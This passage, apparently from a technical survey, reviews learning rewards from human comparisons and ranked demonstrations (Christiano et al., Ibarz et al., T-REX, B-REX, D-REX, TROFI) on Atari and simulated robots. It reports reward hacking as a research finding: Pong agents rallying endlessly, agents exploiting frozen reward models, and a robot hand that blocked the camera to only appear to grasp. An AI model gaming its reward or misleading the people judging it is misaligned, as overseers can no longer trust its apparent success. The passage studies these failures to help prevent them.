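Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. With synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels.

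Enduro, a racing game, was an exception. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so the ordinary algorithm had little to learn from. The judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements beat the one trained on the true score. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the human-trained agent never cleared the first level. Christiano and colleagues think the short clips may have been confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say in *Learning through human feedback*, a short account for DeepMind's website, that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout.

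Every curve for human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the others average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. This is a weakness because deep reinforcement learning varies a lot between runs. When Rahtz reran settings that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, they succeeded only one time in three. The advantages of human feedback on Ant and Enduro have plausible explanations, but one run isn't enough to tell how reliable they are. In addition, one of the researchers gave the answers on Reacher and Cheetah.

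The method is meant for tasks that have no score, and the best-known example is a backflip. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but thought the resulting flip was much less elegant. With 800 comparisons they taught a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves and present videos as evidence, since there was no true reward to measure against.

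### Clips, scores and the choice of pairs

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using synthetic labels.

When Christiano and colleagues replaced the clips with single steps on the robot tasks, performance dropped considerably, and they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Judges needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but once clips were long enough, judging time grew steadily with length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that range, so the length of one to two seconds partly reflects how fast people take in a video.

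Later work treats clip length as a trade-off. *SP3O* (2026) analyses a judge who can watch $N$ steps in total, and so can compare $N/(2L)$ pairs of clips of length $L$. Very short clips force the judge to guess what each action will lead to, while long ones leave few comparisons and a noisier estimate. Knox and colleagues suspect that longer clips make credit assignment harder but show more varied combinations of events. They tried lengths from 1 to 20 steps with noiseless synthetic choices and found no significant effect under their own regret model. When the clip is a whole conversation, the judge sees the full outcome, but the judgement gives the least information about any one turn.

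Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The synthetic judge gave the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it by least squares, much as El Asri and colleagues had done with dialogues. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced all rewards to roughly their sign, neither method was consistently better.

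No people took part, so this result does not show how well people give scores. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons mainly because they found consistent comparisons much easier to give than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still describes the idea that comparisons are easier to give as an assumption behind their popularity.

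In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Rahtz saw the same in early tests, and wondered whether asking about the most uncertain clips favors strange examples over common ones. Rahtz's published code, *learning from human preferences*, picks pairs at random and uses a single network. It also doesn't lower the rate of questions over time or allow for random answers. Agents trained with it still learned to play Pong from synthetic labels and to drive level with other cars in Enduro from human labels.

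Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence for something close to this. In a task where the agent had to move a point across a square to a goal, the clips with the most disagreement often came from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. Answers about these clips could improve the reward model overall without helping the agent with its next steps. Asking only about the agent's most recent behaviour led to faster learning. On simulated walking tasks, performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from older behaviour instead.

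The evidence is mixed, however. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated judges, choosing uncertain pairs gave higher returns than choosing at random, even though more of those pairs ended in ties. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, saw only a modest gain and found that clip length mattered more. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), methods that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar quality on 12 offline control tasks. A reward model can evidently get better at predicting choices without leading to a better policy, so it is hard to judge a method of choosing pairs by the reward model's accuracy alone.

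The results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that a learned reward can be useful without being correct everywhere. In their navigation task, the reward learned from recent clips punished detours more strictly than the true reward did, which helped the agent at that stage of its training. The learned reward may still have been wrong in parts of the square that the agent had left behind or had yet to reach.

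### Why early labels produced endless rallies

In the ablation most relevant to later work, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. This hurt performance. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

The comparisons came from an untrained policy. In Pong, such a policy constantly misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so the clips show many losses and very few wins. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but it gets little evidence about the value of winning a point and even less about long rallies, which an untrained policy never plays. As the policy improves, it spends more of its time in situations for which the reward model has no data.

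Suppose the reward model has learned a reward of −1 for missing the ball, 0.1 for returning it, and 0 for winning a point, because it lacked examples of winning. These numbers are invented, but they fit a beginner's clips quite well, since players who return the ball more often lose fewer points. A rally with 50 returns earns 5, and winning the point after three returns earns 0.3, so the best policy under this reward is to keep the rally going forever. In the real game, the rally earns nothing and the winning shot earns 1.

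Something like the small reward for returning the ball may occur in practice. Rahtz noticed signs of one in a Pong reward model trained on synthetic preferences, although the game gives no points for a return. While new comparisons keep arriving, such a reward probably helps, because an agent has to return the ball before it can win. Without new comparisons, the agent can pursue the reward for its own sake. The hotel dialogues have the same underlying ambiguity, between asking and booking.

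Optimisation makes such errors worse. The predicted return of a trajectory is its true return plus some error,

$$\hat R(\tau)=R(\tau)+E(\tau),$$

and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the whole sum large. If the reward model undervalues some behaviour, the agent simply avoids it. If it overvalues some behaviour, the agent seeks it out and repeats it. Even if the errors average out to zero over all possible behaviour, the ones the agent ends up with will tend to be overestimates. Leike and colleagues explain the Pong rallies in this way. Once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations it has never seen, and it may overestimate them.

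New comparisons correct this mistake because the agent soon repeats it in most of its recent clips. If the Pong agent does little but rally, a judge will eventually compare a clip of a rally with one in which the agent scores, and choose the one with the score. A few such answers lower the value of rallying relative to scoring. The correction depends on the agent sometimes scoring, at least by accident.

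The main argument for gathering comparisons during training is that a person only has to recognise a bad result once the agent has produced it, rather than anticipate every way the reward could go wrong.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can't help much if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In some Atari games, points are so rare that an untrained agent finds none, so every pair of clips shows two equally unsuccessful attempts. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this by starting with an expert game tester's demonstrations, between three and nine episodes per game. They estimated that comparisons alone convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

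Training begins with imitation of the expert. Judges then compare clips from the resulting policy, so even the first comparisons show fairly competent play. The system then goes through 500 rounds of training the policy for 100,000 steps and collecting more comparisons. The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons, which take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour.

The policy is trained with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which estimates the value of each possible action. This method keeps the demonstrations in the training data permanently and adds a loss term that favours the expert's actions over others. Ibarz and colleagues kept most of the 2017 reward model but dropped the ensemble, because using it to choose uncertain pairs had worked no better than choosing at random and had slowed training.

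In some experiments they also created comparisons without asking anyone, by pairing clips from the first policy with random clips from the demonstrations and always labelling the demonstration as better. The first 500 questions yielded 1,000 additional pairs this way. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumes the human's play is always preferable to the agent's.

The table gives average game scores with 6,800 synthetic comparisons. The column for demonstrations and comparisons includes the automatic labels. The last column is for an agent that learned from the same demonstrations but saw the true score.

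| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
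| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A single demonstrated episode often improved performance significantly, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly and the agent soon had nothing left to learn from imitation.

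With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, however, the comparisons seriously damaged the imitated policy unless the researchers added the automatic labels.

Seaquest shows a limit of comparisons that more demonstrations wouldn't remove. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, which the agent never learned to do. Rescuing divers and bringing them to the surface is worth far more than shooting enemies, but a comparison records only which clip was better, not by how much. The reward model can learn how much more a rescue is worth only if other comparisons happen to link the two through rewards of intermediate size.

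### When people tried to help

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiments that used demonstrations, with contractors as judges. Human labels gave better results than synthetic labels only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Part of the reason was that between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistaken, which mattered little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

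The judges had also tried to guide the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In 2017 the same kind of help had produced the best results from human feedback, on Ant and Enduro. Rewarding a useful intermediate step seems to work well as long as the agent can't get that reward more easily another way.

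Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the real ones by adding up both over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, the reward model trained on human answers missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its totals over 1,000 steps followed the true score well. Hero showed a similar pattern. Such imprecise timing of rewards did little harm in Q*bert, but Ibarz and colleagues blame it for some of the loopholes that agents found in other games.

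### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

The Pong rallies came from a reward model trained only on a beginner's play. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on comparisons from an entire successful run could be reused safely. They took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step, which should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. This is a very clear case of reward hacking, and the judge's mistakes can't explain it because the labels were synthetic.

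The comparisons had covered the first agent's whole path from early imitation to successful play. But a new agent takes a different path and probably reaches situations the first never visited. Good results in the original run therefore showed that the reward, corrected along the way, had been good enough for that agent at each stage, but not that the final reward was right for every policy. Jia and colleagues' guarantee likewise depends on how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour.

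Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, the score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but it later recovered. They conclude that keeping a person in the loop is an effective way to prevent reward hacking in Atari games. More recent experiments by Adikari and colleagues are consistent with this. A method that inferred its rewards from demonstrations and then kept them fixed improved early in a simulated hopping task, then steadily declined. It also differed from their own method in other ways, so the fixed reward may not be the only cause.

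Continued feedback can correct only the mistakes that the judge can see. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced this behavior. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help judges estimate depth.

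It also requires someone to answer questions for as long as the agent is learning. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human feedback, contractors labelled new clips about every six hours. This is fairly easy in a simulator, where the agent can try out bad actions without harming anyone. A dialogue system would have to try them on its users, or on a simulated user that may react differently from real ones. The methods that learn from recorded dialogues, and T-REX before them, therefore use no new comparisons during training, which leaves a risk that the policy will exploit errors in the frozen reward.

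## T-REX: rewards from ranked demonstrations, 2019

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed that a fairly small number of judgements, all made before training begins, can be enough to learn a useful reward. Its method, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), starts from a few recorded attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward to the ranking and then trains an agent on that reward.

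Brown and colleagues wanted the agent to do better than the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning seldom achieves this because it usually infers a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal, so an agent that maximises that reward does about as well as the demonstrator, mistakes included. T-REX infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. Suppose three drivers complete a lap in 90, 80 and 70 seconds. If the inferred reward makes the 70-second lap look optimal, the agent has no reason to drive faster. A reward for speed explains the ranking and would also favour a 60-second lap, even though nobody has driven one.

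Any strictly ranked pair also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make every demonstration optimal. But if the faster drivers also took the corners more tightly, a reward for tight corners would fit the ranking equally well, and an agent trained on it might drive in small circles. Whether the agent improves on the demonstrations depends on which reward the network learns. The theory behind D-REX, T-REX's successor, makes this condition more precise.

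### Cutting 66 comparisons into 6,000

For most of the Atari games, the procedure was as follows:

1. Rank 12 complete games, which gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.
2. Pick a pair at random. Cut a stretch of 50 to 100 observations from the worse game, and an equally long one from the better game that starts no earlier. Repeat until there are 6,000 pairs of stretches.
3. Train a reward network with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the stretch from the better game as the preferred one.
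4. Freeze the network and train an agent on its rewards for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward network takes four consecutive screen images as input, with the score and remaining lives hidden. It doesn't need the player's button presses, so video recordings would be enough. Ibarz and colleagues' method also needed the expert's actions.

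Sixty-six examples are very few for a neural network, so Brown and colleagues cut the games into shorter stretches. This makes many labels wrong. Suppose the worse player scores a point every 100 steps on average and the better player one every 50, at random times. In stretches of 50 steps, they average 0.5 points and 1 point respectively. The better player's stretch contains more points in 47% of pairs, the two tie in 35%, and the worse player's stretch contains more in 18%, but the label still ranks the better player's stretch higher.

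Over thousands of pairs, the correct labels outweigh these errors if the better player is better throughout the game. If two games differ only in one decisive mistake, most pairs of stretches don't include it, and the labels then credit ordinary moments of the better game without reason. Meguro and colleagues had accepted a similar risk when they gave every action in a conversation the score of the whole conversation. Christiano and colleagues avoided it because their judges watched the clips they compared.

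The rule about starting times improved the results. Without it, the opening of a good game, when the player has achieved little, could count as better than late play from a poor game. Brown and colleagues note that the rule also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. A network that only measured elapsed time would correctly order every pair with different starting times, without learning anything about good play.

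The network isn't given the elapsed time as input, but the screen shows signs of progress. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with many bricks missing and its lowest to one with the wall intact. The real game gives points only when a brick breaks, while the learned reward is higher at every step after the bricks have gone. The learned reward therefore doesn't match the game's scoring, but it still gives the agent an incentive to break more bricks.

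Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, object that the rule makes the start of a game a lower bound on the reward, when in a contest such as capture-the-flag a losing side should get a lower reward than one that has just started. Their method compares whole trajectories and keeps only some of the frames. Brown and colleagues had to do something similar for Enduro, because training on short stretches produced an agent that scored no points.

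The two stretches in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change how they compare. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues passed the network's output through a sigmoid, which puts every reward between 0 and 1. This keeps the rewards on a manageable scale, but it also gives an agent a positive reward for every extra step it survives.

### Doing better than the best demonstration

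For the main Atari tests, Brown and colleagues partly trained PPO agents on the true score, saved them at intervals, and used the saved agents to produce demonstrations. They ranked these demonstrations by true score. In a second test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ranked the same demonstrations by watching videos in pairs. The table shows average scores for both tests.

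| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | Accuracy of workers' choices | T-REX with workers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
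| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A version of behavioural cloning that works without recorded actions did worse than the average demonstration in every game. T-REX's results are impressive for 66 comparisons, but each score is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

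T-REX scored higher than Ibarz and colleagues' agents in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, but lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. Those agents had thousands of comparisons and far better demonstrations to learn from.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward gave sensible returns for play much better than any demonstration. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, predicted and true returns rose together well beyond the demonstrated range. They agreed less closely in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Space Invaders, the predicted reward was highest for a screen where the player had destroyed all the aliens, which never happened in the demonstrations.

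In Pong, the agent came to prefer long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues had seen. The demonstrations help explain this, because better losing games tend to be longer. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so a 15–21 defeat takes 36 points to play, while a 0–21 defeat takes only 21. A reward for keeping the game going therefore fits the ranking of losing games. The positive reward for every step may have strengthened this preference.

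T-REX's very high score in Q*bert is misleading. The agent had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward predicted true returns poorly in this game, so the score is weak evidence that T-REX inferred the player's goal.

Hero takes place in a maze where the player blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. Crowley and colleagues suggest that different parts of such a long game are hard to compare, because if one clip shows a rescue and the other a fight, the ranking of the demonstrations they came from gives little reason to prefer either.

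Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on 12 games per title by novice human players, ranked by score. It beat the best human game in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, scoring 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. But it scored 0 against the best human score of 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, and 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman. Both games involve mazes and several competing objectives.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots, using between 9 and 40 demonstrations and measuring the distance travelled. The best of HalfCheetah's poorest demonstrations covered 12.5 units, and the agent trained on that set covered 46.9. The demonstrators had mostly crawled, and the agent learned to crawl faster. With better demonstrations, which reached 89.9, the agent covered 143.4 with a gait that Brown and colleagues call near-optimal, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1.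 The poorest Hopper demonstrations reached 3.7, but the agent trained on them reached 15.1, close to the 15.9 achieved with the true reward.

T-REX was much less successful on Ant. With the better of two sets of demonstrations, the agent covered 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration and 182.2 for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward was only weakly related to the true one. All the robot agents also received a standard penalty for large joint forces, but Brown and colleagues confirmed that this penalty alone doesn't make a robot move forward.

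### How good the ranking has to be

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking mistakes by repeatedly swapping neighbours in the true ranking of nine Hopper demonstrations. Performance declined little until about 15% of the pairs (roughly 5 of 36) were in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality, so the test is less informative about judges who occasionally rank a very good attempt below a very bad one.

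The Mechanical Turk test is closer to real use. Six workers judged each pair, and T-REX used the majority choice, leaving out ties and pairs most workers were unsure about. This left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs per game. The majority agreed with the true ranking on 63% to 88% of pairs in seven games and on only 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

The accuracy figures don't predict the results very well. The method worked on Beam Rider with 63% accuracy, while the Pong agent got much worse with 80%. Which pairs the workers get wrong probably matters a great deal, since errors that all favour the same irrelevant feature won't cancel out. Brown and colleagues regard the workers' accuracy as a lower bound, because some may have clicked at random and none had played the games they were judging.

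Ranking demonstrations may not require a judge. Brown and colleagues sorted the robot demonstrations by when the PPO agent had produced them during training, assuming that later attempts were better. HalfCheetah and Hopper agents trained using this ranking beat the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. With the best HalfCheetah demonstrations, the agent covered 154.7 units, slightly more than with the true ranking, though results varied widely between runs. The method needs demonstrations from a learner that improves, and this one improved because it was trained on the true reward. CASPI, the dialogue method, also takes its rollouts from half-trained policies, but it scores them instead of relying on their order.

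Even correct comparisons can mislead T-REX if other comparisons are missing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with three actions, of which only the first earns a reward. One demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the third. Two more almost always take the second action and occasionally take the first. The data contain three correct comparisons, which rank each of the other demonstrators above the one who always takes the third action.

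Two of the three winners mostly take the second action, so if the rewards can't be negative and must add up to one, the best fit gives all the reward to the second action. The data include no comparison between the best demonstrator and the two mediocre ones. Adding one is enough to give the first action the larger reward, so the example mainly shows the risk of incomplete rankings.

### Sampling many rewards instead of fitting one

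T-REX returns a single reward function, although many others may explain the ranking about as well. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, or B-REX, to measure how much a policy's estimated value varies across the plausible reward functions.

The method first trains a network to describe each screen with 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. The training combines the T-REX loss with tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next screen or how far apart two screens are in time. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is $w^\top\phi(s)$, so only the 64 weights in $w$ remain uncertain. If $\Phi_i$ is the sum of $\phi(s)$ over demonstration $i$, the probability of a set of weights given the rankings is

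$$P(w\mid\text{rankings})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{j\succ i}\sigma\big(\beta\,w^\top(\Phi_j-\Phi_i)\big).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the rankings, and β sets how much to trust them. The algorithm proposes a small random change to $w$. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't. Repeating this many times produces a sample of plausible rewards. Because the sums $\Phi_i$ never change, testing a new $w$ takes only a few hundred multiplications. Drawing 100,000 rewards from 66 comparisons took about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train a policy for each candidate reward, which takes more than ten hours for a single Atari sample.

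An agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards did better than T-REX in three of five games, including Breakout (391 against 221), and somewhat worse in Enduro and Seaquest. Brown and colleagues also compared ranked mediocre demonstrations with optimal ones in small grid worlds. Five ranked demonstrations gave a much worse policy than five optimal ones, but with ten of each, the results were practically equal.

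The sampled rewards are most useful for spotting reward hacking. Brown and colleagues estimated the return of several policies under every sampled reward, then compared the averages and the 5th percentiles, the values that 95% of the samples exceed. In Beam Rider, they included a policy that does nothing. Its true score is 0, but it survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stops the game. Its average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents, because a tiny positive reward per step adds up. However, its 5th percentile was −1,557, against 31.5 for the trained agent. Some sampled rewards gave each idle step a small positive value and others a negative one, because comparing trajectories of equal length does not determine the constant added to every step's reward.

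A low 5th percentile doesn't always indicate hacking. In Breakout, a policy that never releases the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, while an excellent policy that actually scored 401 had a 5th percentile of −370. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings couldn't show whether breaking the upper rows of bricks was good or bad. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each policy, ranking the excellent one above the original 12 demonstrations and the idle one below them. The excellent policy's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the idle policy's average prediction fell from 41 to −5.

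The learned reward responded to more than game length. For Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues recorded four human games and cut each to 1,000 steps. In one, the player moved and fired as if playing normally but tried not to hit any enemies. B-REX correctly ranked it below a game played clumsily but in earnest and above one in which the player flew into enemy fire.

### Ranking recorded data

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that a T-REX agent still has to practise in the environment, where it can reach situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Keeping the agent close to recorded behaviour is one way to reduce this risk.

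Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, did this for offline reinforcement learning, with video game development in mind. Studios have large records of people playing but often no reward that captures the behaviour they want. TROFI ranks some of the recorded trajectories, fits a T-REX reward, and uses it to label every step in the dataset. It then looks for a policy π that maximises the average of

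$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2,$$

where $Q$ estimates the future learned reward, $a$ is the recorded action and λ sets the balance between the terms. The second term penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the reward.

On 12 standard datasets of simulated robot movement, TROFI's normalised scores totalled 1,017, compared with 992 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 583 for behavioural cloning. But for each dataset, Sestini and colleagues chose separately what share of the trajectories to rank. With one share for all datasets, the totals were between 960 and 987, slightly below the total with the true reward. Ranking 5% of the trajectories, which can mean only ten for Hopper, usually worked about as well as ranking all of them.

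Good scores on such datasets don't always require a good reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that on many of them, replacing all rewards with zero or a constant worked about as well as using the true reward. This objection mostly doesn't apply to TROFI's robot results, since a constant reward brought the total down to 436. It does apply to the result in a 3D city game, where TROFI scored 34.5, the true reward 34.4 and a constant reward 33.1. On a separate set of robot-hand tasks, TROFI did far worse than behavioural cloning, but so did the true reward, which suggests that the policy algorithm was the cause.

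Sestini and colleagues say TROFI sometimes did better than the true reward because the algorithm could predict future learned rewards more easily. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the correlation between its estimates and the actual future reward was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one also improved performance. The advantage therefore doesn't mean that T-REX had found a more accurate reward. The trajectories were ranked by their true returns, not by people. Moving 20% of them to random places in the ranking lowered the two scores tested only slightly, from 92.5 to 90.0 and from 34.5 to 33.8.

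Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, applied T-REX to a setting closer to dialogue. They collected 819 records of language-model agents diagnosing faults in computer systems, with 12,079 turns in total. A language model scored each complete diagnosis against the known fault, and T-REX turned the resulting ranking into a reward for each turn. Yang and colleagues summarised each state by what the agent had concluded so far, so different investigations could share states. They then trained a policy offline to advise an agent on which component to examine next.

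In six test scenarios, advice based on the learned rewards gave better results on average than advice from behavioural cloning or from a policy trained only on whether the final diagnosis was right. However, the ranking behind the learned rewards also considered how accurately the agent had traced the path from symptom to cause, so part of the gain over that policy may come from a more informative judgement of the whole diagnosis rather than from dividing that judgement among the turns.

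## D-REX: rankings made by adding noise, 2019

T-REX needs a ranking of the demonstrations, which is hard to give if they are all about equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed this requirement with disturbance-based reward extrapolation, or D-REX. The method trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, runs the copy with different amounts of randomness in its actions, and ranks the resulting trajectories on the assumption that more randomness means worse performance. The ranking takes no human time. But every comparison is between more randomness and less, so a reward that fits these comparisons may have little to do with what the demonstrator wanted.

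### From ten recordings to 4,000 ranked pairs

For Atari games, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a policy on 10 unranked demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Let it play 20 games at each of five noise levels, ε = 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At every step it takes a random action with probability ε and the cloned action otherwise.
3. For any two games with different noise levels, label the one with less noise as better.
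4. Fit a reward to these labels with T-REX and train a new agent on it.

Five noise levels with 20 games each give 100 games. Any two levels give 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of games, and there are 10 ways to choose two levels, so the total is 4,000 ranked pairs, compared with 66 in T-REX. For training, Brown and colleagues cut 40,000 pairs of short stretches from these games.

For simulated robots, D-REX used a single demonstration of 1,000 steps and five rollouts at each of 20 noise levels. It left out pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable. With levels 0.05 apart, that keeps 2,625 of the 4,750 pairs with different noise levels.

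The learner gets less information than these numbers suggest, because all the labels rest on one assumption about a few noise levels. If games with 25% noise are on average no worse than games with 2%, 400 labels become useless at once, whereas human judges' mistakes are usually more scattered.

Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions, which it uses for behavioural cloning. The *D-REX Project Page* describes a hypothetical robot that downloads videos from YouTube without knowing which are good. But videos don't record the demonstrator's actions, so the researchers suggest cloning from observations alone as future work. D-REX must also be able to run a partly random policy safely, which T-REX doesn't need to do. The method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) runs the noisy clone inside a learned model of the environment instead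 of the real one. It also ranks the original human demonstrations above all the clone's rollouts.

### Why noise should make the clone worse

Brown and colleagues support the ranking with a simple calculation. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β in every state, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. Then the noisy clone makes a mistake with probability

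$$p_\varepsilon = 1-\beta(1-\varepsilon).$$

If β is 0.6, a 100-step episode contains on average 40 mistakes without noise, 70 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. In long episodes the actual number is seldom far from the average, so noisier rollouts almost always contain more mistakes.

The calculation assumes that each state has only one best action, that the clone is equally reliable everywhere, and that the states it visits are independent of each other. Real tasks break all three assumptions. Many actions hardly matter, while one bad action can ruin the rest of the trajectory. Brown and colleagues also adapt a known bound on how mistakes compound, which allows larger losses as ε grows, but a looser bound doesn't prove that performance gets worse.

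The clone has to be clearly better than random play, or adding noise won't make it much worse. In tests on two robot tasks and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as ε rose, except at the very lowest levels, where a little noise can help. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press a button to release each new ball, and a clone with no randomness may never press it. For this reason, the lowest level for Atari was 2% instead of zero.

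### When an agent can beat its demonstrator

The paper's first theorem gives a condition under which the agent is sure to do better than the demonstrations. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted return under the true reward $R^*$, and $J(\mathcal D)$ the average return of the demonstrations. The learned reward is $\hat R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Its error is $e(s)=R^*(s)-\hat R(s)$, and $\Phi_\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the features along a rollout of π. The agent's policy $\hat\pi$ beats the average demonstration if

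$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\|\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_{\hat\pi}\|_\infty+\frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ picks out the largest absolute value.

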